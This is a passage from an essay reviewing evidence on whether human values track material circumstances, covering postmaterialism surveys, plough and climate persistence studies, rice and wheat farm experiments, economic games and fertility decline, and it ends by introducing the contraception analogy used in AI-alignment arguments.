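In the 1970s, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed another explanation of industrial values, which he later developed with Christian Welzel in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). It has two parts. People give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who can't count on food or safety care most about getting them. People also form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. Someone who grew up hungry will therefore go on worrying about security after becoming rich. Her children, who have never been hungry, will take security for granted and care more about what Inglehart and Welzel call *self-expression*, which includes choosing how to live, having a say in decisions and tolerating people who live differently.

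This account doesn't depend on competition between societies. It also predicts a delay, because a country's values should change mainly as older people die and younger ones replace them. A difference between people born at different times is called a *cohort effect*, and a change that comes with getting older is called an *age effect*. A single survey can't show which of these explains a gap between young and old. Suppose that in 1970, 20% of 25-year-olds gave priority to self-expression, compared with 5% of 65-year-olds. If the gap exists because people become more cautious with age, only about 5% of the younger group should still give it priority in 2010, when they are 65, but if it comes from their upbringing, about 20% should.

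Inglehart began his surveys in western Europe in 1970. He asked people to choose among goals, some of which he called materialist, such as keeping order and fighting rising prices, and others postmaterialist, such as free speech and more say in government. At first, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists about four to one, but by 2006 the two groups were roughly equal. Each cohort became more or less materialist as the economy changed, especially inflation, but none became steadily more materialist as it aged.

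This is good evidence against a simple age effect, but it doesn't prove that values stay fixed after childhood. If ageing made people more materialist while growing prosperity made everyone less so at the same rate, each cohort would also appear stable. No statistical method can fully separate the effects of ageing and prosperity from such data without a further assumption, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus their year of birth. Fast changes help a little, because if values shift within a few years, adults must be changing too. Hanson, quoted in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), writes that when a nation has an unusual jump in wealth, it has a similar jump in the values that go with wealth. Inglehart himself came to think that attitudes to gender equality and homosexuality could change much faster than one generation replaces another, once people believed that most others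 had changed.

The World Values Survey places countries on a scale that runs from survival values to self-expression values. Richer countries generally score higher on self-expression. But the scale counts happiness and trust in other people as well as tolerance and political activity, and people may be happier and more trusting because their lives are safer. Part of the correlation between wealth and self-expression could arise because the scale measures security along with the values that security is supposed to produce.

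The survey has also recorded reversals. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians became poorer and less secure, and in the 1990s they moved towards survival values, as Inglehart's theory predicts. They also became more religious. According to Inglehart, 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, but 43 of the 49 became less so from then until about 2019. The United States, which had long been far more religious than expected for its wealth, had the steepest decline in that second period.

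The seventh wave of the survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, makes it hard to believe that all countries' values are moving in one direction. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values had grown further apart, above all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. In the earliest surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought it important for children to learn obedience. In the latest, the figures were 18% and 49%. Pakistan had become richer in the meantime, so growing wealth can't by itself explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes had similar values. But a country's values have become easier to predict from those of its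 neighbours, which suggests that regional traditions affect how people respond to greater security.

### The plough

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied values that may have outlasted the work that produced them. They tested an idea Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Women can farm with a hoe about as well as men, but controlling a plough and the animal that pulls it takes upper-body strength. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children often did, and is hard to combine with looking after small children. Where people used ploughs, men therefore did more of the work in the fields and women more of the work at home. Boserup suggested that people then came to see this division as natural.

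Alesina and his colleagues used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 societies that records whether each traditionally farmed with a plough. They matched these societies to the languages spoken today to estimate what share of each country's population had ancestors who used a plough. In a country where everyone had such ancestors, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower than in a country where nobody did, after controlling for income and several historical conditions. The average share across countries was about 50%. People with plough-using ancestors were also more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.

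Peoples who already believed in male authority may have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this, the researchers looked at which crops the land suited. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, and farmers' beliefs about women don't affect which of these crops the land suits. Comparisons based only on this difference gave the same result. They would be misleading if land suited to wheat also affected women's position in another way, for instance by making it easier for states to tax grain and raise armies.

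The children of immigrants provide another check, because they grow up under the laws and in the economy of their parents' new country. In the United States, daughters of immigrants from countries with a plough tradition were still a few percentage points less likely to work outside the home. Children of immigrants in Europe showed a similar pattern. The gap is much smaller than the one between countries. Either the values fade after migration, or much of the difference between countries comes from laws and employers that immigrants leave behind.

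The result is hard to reconcile with Morris's scheme, in which hoe users and plough users were both farmers and should both have accepted male authority. Modern countries that run on fossil fuels should also have moved towards equality, whatever tools their ancestors used. Bisin mentions earlier research on the plough as an example of technology, institutions and attitudes developing together, which would explain why the attitudes can outlast the technology. For example, if employers expect women to stay at home, families have less reason to train daughters for a career, and the employers then find few qualified women.

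### When following tradition pays

The plough study shows that old circumstances can have lasting effects, but Boserup's idea doesn't predict how long those effects should last. Giuliano and Nunn took up that question in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They started from a theory that biologists and anthropologists had developed to explain why people copy their elders. Copying saves effort, but when conditions often change from one generation to the next, what suited the grandparents may no longer work.

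A simple model shows how this affects the number of traditionalists. Suppose that people who work things out for themselves always find the right way to live, but spend a fifth of its benefit on doing so. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. When the environment changes, every old way of life stops working. The two kinds of people do equally well when a traditionalist has an 80% chance of copying something that still works. If *s* is the chance that the environment stays the same for a generation, and *x* is the share of traditionalists, that chance is

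*q* = *s*[(1 − *x*) + *xq*].

Copying succeeds only if the person being copied worked out the answer or copied it successfully, and the environment has not changed since. Setting *q* to 0.8 gives the share of traditionalists at which neither they nor the people who work out answers for themselves have an advantage. If the environment changes in 5% of generations, 79% of people will be traditionalists. If it changes in 15%, only 29% will be, and at 20% or more tradition disappears.

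To measure instability, Giuliano and Nunn used temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed for the years 500 to 1900 from evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. They averaged the temperature over each 20-year generation in the places where people's ancestors lived, and calculated how much these 70 averages varied. The World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone to whom tradition is important. In about 75 countries, people whose ancestors experienced more instability cared less about tradition. A one-standard-deviation increase in instability went with a decrease of roughly a third of a standard deviation in the importance of tradition.

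Giuliano and Nunn then checked whether customs had lasted longer where the climate was stable. Women's participation in work, polygamy and marriage between cousins had all changed less among peoples from stable climates. Immigrants to the United States whose ancestors came from such places were more likely to marry within their own group and to speak their ancestral language at home. Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada whose ancestors lived in stable climates were also more likely to speak their ancestral language.

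This study tests fit more directly than the plough study does. It measures both a value, respect for tradition, and the circumstance in which that value should help, and it uses a mechanism to predict when the value will be strong. The opposite result was plausible, because from Michele Gelfand's theory that groups under threat develop strict norms, one might predict that people in unstable climates would hold on to their customs more firmly. The two theories are compatible if strict norms help against dangers that recur in every generation, but tradition fails when each generation meets different ones.

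The study doesn't measure, however, whether people who abandoned tradition in unstable climates did better. Average temperatures changed by a fraction of a degree, and the effect on harvests would have varied from place to place. It is also odd that indifference to tradition would persist among the descendants of people who passed on so little, since those descendants answered the survey about a century after the climate data end. Parents could transmit a general willingness to question customs without transmitting the customs themselves, but the study doesn't show how.

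### Neighbours and noise

Studies that connect present values to the distant past often report very strong results. The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many of them. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he examined 27 such studies in leading journals and found that their predictions tended to be wrong in the same direction in neighbouring places. This is Galton's problem again, and Kelly showed that it could seriously affect research on history.

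Kelly replaced each study's historical variable with *spatial noise*, random numbers generated so that nearby places get similar values. A map of such noise has high and low regions, like a map of rainfall, but they are unrelated to anything that happened there. In most of the studies he examined, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. The historical variables could also "explain" noise. In another paper, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

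Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), confirmed mathematically that two unrelated variables can appear strongly related when both vary smoothly across a map. This problem could affect both the plough study and the climate study, because plough farming was practised across most of Europe, North Africa and Asia but was rare in Africa south of the Sahara, and climates also vary smoothly from place to place.

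The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth defended this kind of research in *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021). Defenders can reply that noise can fit well even when the historical cause is real. If the plough changed gender attitudes across a whole region, random numbers that happened to be high in that region would also appear to explain the attitudes. Kelly's test therefore shows that researchers can't use the data to distinguish the plough's effect from that of other things that vary in the same way, but it doesn't show that the plough had no effect. Controls for geography, like controls for shared ancestry, can also remove part of a real effect.

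Defenders can also point to comparisons among children of immigrants rather than among countries. These children live in the same place, so differences in local climate or law can't explain why they differ. This only partly answers the objection, because thousands of immigrants' daughters may come from a few dozen countries, and neighbouring countries of origin still resemble each other in religion, wealth and much else. Comparing groups from the same region, with the same religion but different farming tools, would be more convincing than a larger sample. The climate study is somewhat better protected against coincidence because it tests the same prediction about several customs, on more than one continent. But if all the tests use the same map of ancestral climates, a coincidence in that map could affect all of them.

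### Values that outlive their circumstances

If the plough did shape attitudes to women, those attitudes have survived in economies where hardly anyone ploughs. This counts against Morris's maxim, at least if the maxim means that each age gets its values promptly. It is compatible with the view that people acquired the attitudes because they once suited the work, since cultural evolutionists expect values to lag behind changes in circumstances.

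Defenders of the theory need to say beforehand how long a value should last, because if they could appeal to delay whenever they liked, no result could count against the theory. The plough results may involve a shorter delay than they seem to. The *Ethnographic Atlas* mostly describes societies as observers found them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so in many places people gave up the plough only a few generations ago. If each generation kept 90% of the difference between two peoples, 66% of it would remain after four generations and 35% after ten. A difference that remained at full strength for ten generations would need another explanation, such as laws that keep women out of work or some benefit that the old attitudes still bring.

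Giuliano and Nunn offer a way to predict how fast values change without first examining the values themselves. If they are right, the grandchildren of immigrants from plough-using countries should differ less from other Americans than the immigrants' children did, and the difference should shrink fastest in families whose ancestors lived in unstable climates.

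## Experiments that change people's circumstances

Peoples who used the plough differed from their neighbours in many other ways, so even a good historical record leaves several possible causes for their attitudes. People also choose circumstances that suit them, or create them through niche construction. For example, sociable families might dig a canal and grow rice beside it, while loners plant wheat on a hill. If a coin toss had instead decided which families went where, the two groups would have been alike on average at the start. Any large difference that appeared later would probably come from what happened to them after the toss.

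Random assignment doesn't show whether people's values or only their beliefs have changed, though. Families by the canal may help their neighbours because they have come to feel obliged to, or because they have learned that neighbours who get help will turn up to repair the canal. In the second case they still want a good harvest, and only their belief about how to get it has changed. An observer would see the same helpfulness in both cases until the canal was no longer needed. People who helped for the harvest would then stop as soon as they understood the new situation, while people who felt obliged would carry on for some time.

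### Two state farms in Ningxia

In the 1950s, the Chinese government came close to assigning people to rice or wheat farming at random. It founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in the north-west, and sent veterans, ordinary citizens and later city youths to work on them. Lianhu grew paddy rice, while Qukou grew wheat because most of its land lay 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high for affordable irrigation. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, used the farms to test the *rice theory*, which holds that rice farming makes people more collectivist, meaning more attached to close relationships and less to personal independence. Rice farmers rely on their neighbours' help because they share irrigation and their crop takes about twice as much labour as wheat.

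*What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat* reports on young people the government sent in 1960 from Zhejiang, a province that grows rice, to two farms in Ningxia. They had almost no say in where they went. Officials who wanted to use their familiarity with rice would have sent them to Lianhu, the rice farm, but farm records show that nearly equal numbers went to each farm. Hardly any of them had farmed either crop before. The farms had similar temperatures and rainfall and belonged to the same state body, which let families keep their own profits at almost the same time on both.

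In 2017, Talhelm and Dong tested 104 farmers from Lianhu and 130 from Qukou. The farmers drew circles for themselves and their relatives or friends, and the researchers took a relatively large circle for oneself as a sign of individualism. The farmers also imagined doing business with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish that person. Finally, they chose which two of three things belonged together. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot, which it eats, counted as *holistic* thinking, and pairing it with a cat, another animal, counted as *analytic*.

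| Task | Rice farmers compared with wheat farmers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Circle for oneself, compared with family | Smaller | 0.18 |
| Circle for oneself, compared with friends | No statistically significant difference | 0.07 |
| Treating a friend better than a stranger | More | 0.18 |
| Pairing things by their relationship | More often | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.18 is small. The farm would account for about 3% of the variation between people, and a randomly chosen rice farmer would be more collectivist than a randomly chosen wheat farmer about 60% of the time. But the gap in favouritism towards friends was about half the size of one that earlier researchers found between American and Singaporean students.

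The case for random assignment covers how people came to the farms, but not who stayed. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had grown up on the farms, so most were there because of their parents. If young people who disliked depending on neighbours were more likely to leave Lianhu than Qukou, average values on the two farms could have come to differ without rice farming changing anyone's values. Participants also volunteered after hearing about the study from local leaders, so they may not represent either farm well.

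The study also compares only two farms. Testing 234 people helps to establish that the farms differ, but the difference could have come from anything else that distinguished Lianhu from Qukou, such as an unusually good school or a quarrelsome manager. If rice had no effect and the farms differed for some such reason, the rice farm would still have a 1 in 2 chance of being the more collectivist one. Studying ten pairs of farms would be far more convincing than testing ten times as many farmers on these two.

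Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and the difference in how farmers paired things appeared only after they adjusted for characteristics such as age and mothers' education. Without adjustment, the correlation was 0.04. They also added the family drawings when the first farmers struggled to think of friends, and discarded a questionnaire that gave unreliable answers. These were sensible decisions in the field, but they make the exact results less certain.

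It is also doubtful that the tasks measure values well. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot shows how someone thinks, but not necessarily what they want or approve of. The business task comes closer, and its clearest result was that rice farmers punished the stranger more harshly. They may feel less obligation to outsiders, or they may care about strangers as much as wheat farmers do but believe that unpunished cheating by outsiders is more dangerous to people who depend on each other.

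A water shortage provided some further evidence. Because of it, Lianhu has made about a third of its farmers switch to dryland crops each year since 2000, in rotation. In the year of the study, 38% of the Lianhu participants grew no rice, and the share of rice on a farmer's own land didn't predict any of the results. Their attitudes evidently didn't depend on whether they were growing rice that year. But they still lived among rice farmers and would need their neighbours' help again soon, so a self-interested farmer would also have had good reason to stay loyal.

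### Habits carried from one game to another

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) assigned participants' circumstances using a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 or 6 points, depending on the version, and the other player gets nothing.

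In the version that favoured cooperation, defecting on a cooperative partner earned 5 points, and there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner. Suppose the partner cooperates until someone betrays him and defects from then on. A player who betrays him gains 1 point at once but loses 3 in every later round. On average there are seven more rounds, so the expected later loss is 21 points. In the other version, defecting earned 6 points and the chance of another round was only 1/8. A player who betrayed the partner then gained 2 points at once and lost only about 0.43 later on average, so defecting earned more than cooperating.

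After about fifty rounds, the 96 participants played several one-off games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, those who had played the cooperative version gave away 22.7% of their money on average, compared with 9.5% for the others. Peysakhovich and Rand had set the starting payments so that the cooperative players were no richer by this stage. However, they had assigned the versions by session, and there were only six sessions. Even if all three cooperative sessions were more generous than the other three, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. In an online experiment with 237 Americans, participants gave 27.4% after the cooperative version and 16.5% after the other, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

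Beliefs about other people changed too. In a game where one player could entrust money to another, participants from the cooperative version expected to get 48 units back, while the rest expected 33. Expecting a larger return can't explain what they gave in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision. They might still have given more because they believed the recipient would have been generous to them. To make this unlikely, Peysakhovich and Rand told the online participants that the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games. They concluded that the games had probably changed people's preferences, including their sense of what was appropriate, though they couldn't completely rule out beliefs about recipients.

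Another belief could have had the same effect. Many people want to behave as others do in the same situation, and fifty rounds of cooperation are a strong hint about how people behave in this laboratory. A participant with that wish would give more after the cooperative version, just as Hadza newcomers share more when they join a generous camp. Only the participant's belief about what was normal would have changed, not the wish to follow it.

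Participants may also have acted from habit. The effect was concentrated among the 65 who missed at least one of three puzzles that are easy to get wrong by answering too quickly. Among the 31 who got all three right, Peysakhovich and Rand found no clear effect. If people drop the extra generosity when they stop to think, it looks more like an automatic response than something they feel bound by. But the experimenters didn't assign people to be reflective, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Peysakhovich and Rand also acknowledge that attempts to show the role of intuition by making people decide quickly have had mixed results.

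People who have adopted a norm should also be willing to enforce it. In a second experiment with 122 participants, those who had played the cooperative version were more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards someone else. In a later study, *From good institutions to good norms*, participants who had played a game with a central authority that punished people also gave more in the dictator game afterwards, but this experience had no significant direct effect on their own willingness to punish. They may have learned to leave enforcement to others.

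### Imagined villages

Apparent differences in values can come entirely from different beliefs about the facts. In *Preferences for redistribution are sensitive to perceived luck, social homogeneity, war and scarcity*, Nettle and Saxe (2020) asked British adults about imaginary villages where everyone had a garden of the same size. Participants decided what share of the harvest each villager should have to put into a common store. In each of the first six studies, 100 people judged between four and eight villages.

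When luck accounted for 80% of the harvest, participants set the share 7 to 17 percentage points higher than when it accounted for little or none. They set it slightly lower when the villagers differed in beliefs, customs and appearance. Nettle and Saxe had predicted that war would raise the share, but at first it seemed to lower it by 7 points. They then realised that they had described the village as fighting over "land and resources", which suggested that food was short. When they mentioned only a war with a neighbouring village, the share rose by 8 points. In a further study that varied war and scarcity separately, war raised the share by about 6 points and scarcity lowered it by about 6.

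On average, participants' highest answers were 46 points above their lowest, and only 6% gave every village the same answer. They probably applied the same standards to different facts, rather than changing their values several times within one short survey. They also distinguished between what was right and what would work, since they favoured more sharing in wartime even though they expected more cheating.

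Seeing several villages in a row may have encouraged people to vary their answers, so Nettle and Saxe showed 1,795 other people just one village each. Participants chose a share of 43.4% when luck mainly determined the harvest and 39.7% when effort did. This small difference was not statistically significant in the originally planned sample of 600. Nettle and Saxe then tripled the sample and used a stricter threshold because they had looked at the data early. These participants treated sharing as a moral matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average moral conviction about it was 67, compared with 46 for the shape of the village's houses and 79 for the death penalty.

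Nettle and Saxe suggest that people disagree about redistribution partly because they have different beliefs about their society. Conservatives did think luck mattered less, even in the imaginary village where the researchers had told them how much it mattered. But beliefs about luck accounted for only about an eighth of the link between people's politics and their support for welfare in Britain, and less in the earlier studies. Other beliefs could explain some of the rest, but so could party loyalty, self-interest or a real difference in values. Since all the participants were British, the studies can't show whether people elsewhere would judge the same villages by the same standards.

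These experiments show why researchers should be careful with surveys that compare countries. If Danes support redistribution more than Americans do, they may care more about equality, or they may think success depends more on luck.

### Sharing an uncertain catch

Experimenters can also imitate the uncertainty of foragers' hunting. In *Risk and the evolution of human exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012) tested whether unpredictable food leads people to share. As Kurzban (2012) describes in *Risk & Sharing*, students at Chapman University controlled figures in a simple video game. In each round they could hunt, for large but uncertain rewards, or gather, for a small and nearly certain one. They put food into their own pot, which held at most 18 units, or gave it to someone else, and they earned money for what went into their pot.

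The limit meant that a successful hunter could catch more than he could use. Suppose two hunters each catch either 36 units or nothing, with equal probability. Alone, each can use 18 units half the time, an average of 9. If they share the surplus, each gets 18 units unless both fail, an average of 13.5. Two gatherers who each find 9 units every round gain nothing by sharing.

Participants hardly shared after gathering, but shared more and more after hunting, especially with people who had shared with them before. They could talk to each other, but nobody had told them to set up such exchanges. However, participants chose whether to hunt or gather. Those who were inclined to share, or who trusted others to do so, may have been more willing to risk hunting, so part of the difference may be due to who chose to hunt. Assigning each participant to either hunt or gather would have ruled this out.

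The game also made theft impossible, so it could not test Hawkes's explanation that hunters give because refusing would leave them worse off. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) therefore let players try to take food from one another, and let the victims resist at a loss to both sides. Many players began by taking, but over time they shifted to giving and receiving voluntarily.

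Both games show that people can discover reciprocal sharing when their luck varies, but neither shows that they came to value it. Players who cared only about money would also start giving once they realised that others gave in return. It would be better evidence of a changed value if players kept giving in a round they knew was the last. The games also don't establish that reciprocity is why real foragers share, and the Ache data on meat count against it.

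Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, ran a similar test with people who live partly from hunting, fishing and gathering in villages on Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. They added random losses and voluntary sharing to a game about contributing to a common fund. When players could build reputations, more help went to those in need. The results fit both *indirect reciprocity*, in which third parties help people who have helped others, and a local norm of helping the needy. The players already lived with that norm, so the game may have brought out a value they had learned long before.

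Scarcity can also change how people cooperate without changing what they want. In *Dying to cooperate*, people played an online hunting game in which they had to keep their figures alive. They could catch a hare, which always provided 100 calories, or join a stag hunt, which had a 50% chance of providing 200. The lower their reserves, the more often they chose the stag hunt, especially in harsh environments. They were trying to survive throughout, and cooperation became a better way to do it. This doesn't conflict with Nettle and Saxe's finding that people favour less redistribution when food is scarce, because working together to get food is different from giving up some of what one has.

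### An experiment that could separate values from beliefs

Suppose a government plans to bring irrigation to 40 villages and uses a lottery to decide which half get a shared canal that everyone must maintain and which half get a separate pump for each household. Researchers measure people's generosity beforehand and return five years later, tracing those who have moved away. They ask each person to divide a day's wage with an anonymous household in a distant district, which can never repay the gift or find out who gave it.

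Before people decide, the researchers ask them to guess what others usually give, and pay them for accurate guesses. They then tell everyone the true figure and let them decide again. Suppose canal villagers at first give 30% and pump villagers 20%. If the canal villagers had also guessed higher, and both groups give 25% once they know the true figure, the first gap probably came from different beliefs about what people usually give. If the gap remains even though both groups now expect the same behaviour from others, it more likely comes from a difference in values.

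The researchers would have to check that people believed what they were told. Nettle and Saxe told some participants that luck mainly determined the harvest, but these participants rated luck's importance at only 52 out of 100 on average. People may also have beliefs that nobody thought to ask about, such as that God rewards generosity. It would then be unclear whether their behaviour reflected their beliefs or their values, an ambiguity that can be stated mathematically for any attempt to infer values from behaviour. Still, the experiment would rule out the most obvious beliefs as explanations, and its 40 separately assigned villages would provide much better evidence than two farms.

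To test whether the value lasted, the researchers could return after some canal villages had switched to pumps for an unrelated reason, such as a collapsed dam. If people there still gave more several years after they stopped needing their neighbours, they could hardly be doing so to secure help with the canal.

### From minutes and decades to centuries

Peysakhovich and Rand measured generosity immediately after the repeated games. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that experience in one setting can affect behaviour in another, but weak evidence about values, which have to last. A person who gives an extra tenth of his money just after the games may be back to normal the next day. Repeating such experiences every day for years might have a more lasting effect, but a single laboratory session can't show that it does.

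The state farms had existed for about sixty years when Talhelm and Dong tested the farmers. The difference in holistic thinking between the two farms was 28% as large as the difference between northern and southern China. Talhelm and Dong suggest that the larger difference built up over many generations, as southern villages developed institutions such as family clans that reinforced the effects of rice. But much of the gap between north and south may instead have nothing to do with rice. Comparing the two farms can't settle which explanation is right, because neither farm has the clans or anything else that is peculiar to the south.

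If growing rice can change people within sixty years, giving it up might change them back just as quickly. The farm study supports the idea that circumstances shape values, but it makes it less plausible that a plough or a climate could affect them centuries later without something else to sustain the effect. Talhelm and Dong point out that students and café customers who have never farmed also differ between rice and wheat regions. But these comparisons are between whole regions, where schools, clans and family customs may sustain the differences. If the water shortage ever forces Lianhu to give up rice altogether, researchers could see how quickly its people become more like those of Qukou.

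## Values that do not fit

A value that harms the people who hold it, or leaves them with fewer descendants, is much harder to explain by fit than one that would do them little harm, such as continued loyalty to neighbours among farmers who have given up rice. The best-documented example is the preference for small families in rich countries. People there have more food and safer births than nearly anyone in the past, yet in most of these countries women have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady without immigration. Behavioural ecologists usually expect people to be well adapted to present conditions, but *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that these researchers have tended to assume industrial populations are an exception.

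### Why people in rich countries have few children

Small families might still produce more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with four, and children who start life healthier or better educated might raise larger families themselves. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of such a trade-off in church records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* reports that children whose parents deliberately stopped having babies grew up taller on average, a sign of better health and nutrition.

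Healthier children make up for a small family only if they have many more children themselves. If a couple with four children has eight grandchildren, a couple with two can overtake them only if their children average more than four each. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson looked for this effect in about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and in their descendants (*Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness*, 2012). Across four generations, the descendants of people who had few children reached higher social positions, especially if the family had started out well off. But they did not have more children, so people with small families ended up with fewer descendants.

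Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013) point out in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* that in modern societies where few children die, people with many siblings tend to do worse on school tests and earn less. Parents who choose small families may also be more ambitious for their children, which would account for part of the difference.

A future famine or war would have to be extraordinary for wealth to make up for having fewer children. If small families have three-quarters as many children as large ones in every generation, their descendants will be about 32% as numerous after four generations. A crisis would then have to kill more than two-thirds of the larger group, and nobody in the smaller one, for the smaller group to outnumber the larger.

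Another explanation is mismatch, meaning that people may have inherited desires that used to lead to large families and no longer do. In the simplest version, they want sex, and contraception now lets them have it without children. This can't fully explain the decline, because French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. A better version starts from parents' desire to equip their children for life. Where people lived by hunting or farming, extra skill or food could help a child only up to a limit. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a theory in which labour markets remove that limit, since more schooling can nearly always lead to a better job. Parents therefore keep investing in a few children. The Swedish results fit this well, because the investment raised the descendants' status without increasing their number.

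Cultural evolutionists add that people copy the successful, who may have succeeded partly because they had few children to look after. Some evidence comes from Brazil, where the Globo television network reached different areas in different years. Most of the leading women in its soap operas had one child or none. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that birth rates fell after the network arrived. Parents in those areas also became more likely to name babies after the characters.

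If imitation explains low fertility, successful people should have fewer children than others, at least when the decline begins. Among the Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, the better off had fewer. But among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on military aptitude tests had more children, according to research cited in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*. Yet Swedish birth rates have fallen well below two children per woman. In the Spanish villages, short parents, who were typically poorer, were more likely to limit their families. Tight budgets are a likelier reason than imitation of the rich.

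Investment in children and imitation may each explain a different stage of the decline in family size. Schooling could have made small families worthwhile for some parents, and others could then have copied them without gaining anything. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing places where television arrived years before skilled jobs with places where the jobs came first. A delayed benefit is a less likely explanation, because it predicts extra descendants and the Swedish families didn't have them.

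### Customs that harm the people who keep them

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that his colleagues were too ready to assume that any long-lived custom must be useful. He thought people in small societies, like people everywhere, could keep harmful customs for generations because they misunderstood the harm or because the customs suited those in power.

One of Edgerton's cases was the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea. On her wedding night, a bride had sex with many men of her husband's clan. Women repeated the ritual at other times because people believed it promoted fertility, but it seems to have caused infections that left many women infertile. The Marind-anim raided their neighbours and carried off children to raise as their own. He also discussed the Tasmanians, who stopped eating scaled fish more than three thousand years ago, although they lived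 beside the sea and sometimes went hungry.

Defenders of the fit explanation reply that such customs had hidden benefits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper mainly about AI, argues that even very persistent harmful practices usually survive because they bring "some countervailing benefits". The Marind-anim rituals may have bound clans together and so helped them raise large war parties. The archaeologist Harry Allen suggested that Tasmanians did well to spend their time on seals and seabirds, which supplied the fat they needed in a cold climate.

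Until someone tests these replies, they are no more credible than Barash's account of jealous bluebirds. If fat was the reason Tasmanians stopped fishing, they should have continued in places or seasons where seals were scarce. If the rituals held war parties together, clans that gave them up should have become weaker than their neighbours. Researchers would also need to establish the size of the harm. An epidemic of sexually transmitted disease reached the Marind-anim in the early twentieth century, so it is hard to know how infertile they were before.

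A harmful custom can also last because selection between groups is slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up or were wiped out by their neighbours. At those rates, a custom that helped groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals. The Marind-anim ritual could therefore have lasted for twenty generations without any hidden benefit. Edgerton's examples are strong evidence that old customs need not be good for the people who keep them, but they are compatible with the view that selection eventually removes harmful customs.

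### When mismatch is a prediction

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. Someone who likes sugar, for example, goes on liking it when it rots his teeth. Samuelson and Swinkels's model explains why selection would produce wants of this kind. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined creatures who aimed to maximise fitness. They would never have sex with birth control, and they would eat only because they had worked out that they needed food to reproduce.

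If Tooby and Cosmides are right, people should sometimes act against their reproductive interests in unfamiliar surroundings. But this expectation is too general to predict which surroundings will have this effect or what people will do in them, so a theorist could use it to excuse any failure of fit.

In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people feel little desire for anyone they lived closely with as young children. These would usually have been siblings, so the aversion would have prevented inbreeding. If he was right, unrelated children who grow up together should also feel little desire for each other, even though their marriage would carry no risk of inbreeding. Many Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl and marry her to their son when both were grown. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had met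 later, particularly if the girl had arrived before she was three.

Westermarck's theory passes the four tests. Wolf could measure when each girl arrived without relying on how her marriage turned out, and the theory predicted which couples would have trouble and explained why. The theory would have been wrong if the adopted brides had been as fertile and contented as the others. The case also illustrates how a custom can survive despite lowering fertility, since parents who adopted a bride saved the expense of an ordinary wedding.

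Someone who claims that people in rich countries have few children because their minds evolved in the Stone Age could also have explained birth rates that rose with wealth, by saying that people could finally satisfy an ancient desire for children. The claim doesn't explain why American birth rates rose for about two decades in the middle of the twentieth century and then fell. The theory about schooling is easier to prove wrong, because it predicts that families will shrink where parents can improve their children's prospects by spending more on them, and stay large where they can't.

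### The dispute over contraception

Contraception has become a standard example in arguments about AI. The argument is that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they use birth control, so engineers who train an AI to do something shouldn't expect it to want that thing.

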